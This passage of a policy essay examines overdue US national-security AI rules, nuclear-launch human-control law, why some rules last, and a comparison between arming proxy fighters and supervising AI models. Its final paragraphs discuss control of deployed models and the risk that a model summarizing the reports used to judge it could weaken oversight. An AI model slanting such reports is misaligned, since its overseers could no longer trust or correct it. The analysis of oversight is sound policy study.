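Two policies were due sooner, by 3 September. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had to write one for governing AI in national security systems. The president had re-established that committee in June, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026). The other, a revision of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

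By early December 2026, neither policy had appeared in public. The latest public version of the directive is still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Officials may have issued a classified policy, or may publish one under another name, since the administration now calls AI "super intelligence" in official documents, as MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports. Unless the policies were issued secretly, agencies are under firm orders to adopt and share AI while the rules meant to govern it are three months late.

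NSPM-11 also cancelled the 2024 national security memorandum and its associated guidance, including their reported limits on AI in nuclear launch decisions. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, although a classified annex may. Congress had separately included a statement of policy in the defence authorization act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. That statement is still law because a president can't rescind a statute by memorandum.

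### What makes a rule last

A statute protects a rule from the Barrier Removal Board, but staff cuts can still weaken the rule. Congress created the weapons-testing office by law, so it still exists, but it has lost about three quarters of its authorized civilian posts. Rules with less legal weight are easier to ignore. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of responsible AI, told NPR that the department's six guidelines came in a memo rather than a formal instruction. Directive 3000.09 ranks between a statute and a memo. It binds the department, but the department can rewrite it. The 2023 version also lets the deputy secretary waive its senior review, but not its legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

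Hardware can hold a rule in place when people are in a hurry. A memo can waive a policy against connecting two networks, but someone still has to install the cable, which takes time and leaves evidence. If Blair was right about the zeros, though, a lock works only when whoever sets the code wants it to, and the officers who controlled the setting wanted nothing to delay a launch. An agency that puts a policy gate around an AI agent should give control of the gate's settings to someone who isn't judged by how much the agent gets done.

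An independent enforcer can notice when a rule is no longer followed in practice, as Congress did in Europe in 1960. GAO can expose a problem but can't force anyone to fix it. By 22 October, the Pentagon had agreed to GAO's two recommendations on responsible AI but had not carried them out. Congress will get another chance to intervene when a Pentagon committee on advanced AI reports to it. The defence authorization act requires that report by 31 January 2027, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

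Rules may last longest when they take little effort to follow. Turning a second key takes a few seconds, so crews had little reason to seek an exemption. The September coding rules should survive for a similar reason, since they mostly apply the reviews that human-written code already needs. Those reviews become a burden only if agents write far more code than people did. Rules that require a reviewer for every action, or that make an analyst work without half the evidence, give people a daily reason to seek a waiver. There are only a handful of cases here, and the durable rules often had more than one protection, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. The cases do suggest that an agency should be wary of adopting a strict rule that would be too burdensome to keep in a war.

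### Sponsors and their proxies

Governments faced a similar problem when they armed foreign fighters. In the 1980s the United States sent weapons to Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army through Pakistan's intelligence service, which chose the groups that received them. The Americans had little control over those choices, but they needed Pakistan's territory and cooperation. After the war, the CIA spent years trying to buy back Stinger anti-aircraft missiles.

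Dependence on Pakistan also weakened a rule set by statute. From 1985, American law made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. President Reagan kept signing the certificates while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. After the Soviet army left in February 1989, the United States needed Pakistan less. President George H. W. Bush signed one more certificate that October, then refused to sign in 1990, enforcing the law for the first time.

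The comparison with AI partly fails because an agency has much better means of supervising a model than the CIA had with the Afghan rebels. Rebel commanders had their own territory, followers and aims, and could look for other sponsors. A model runs on the agency's machines, and the agency can record its actions, restart it or replace it with a competitor's model. Replacing Claude took eight months, which is less time than it would take to find another army.

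The AI case is harder in another respect. Unlike the rebels, who did not write the CIA's assessments of their reliability, an embedded model may summarize the reports, logs and complaints that its supervisors use to judge it. An agency that comes to depend on the model for that work can become less able to notice that supervision has weakened.
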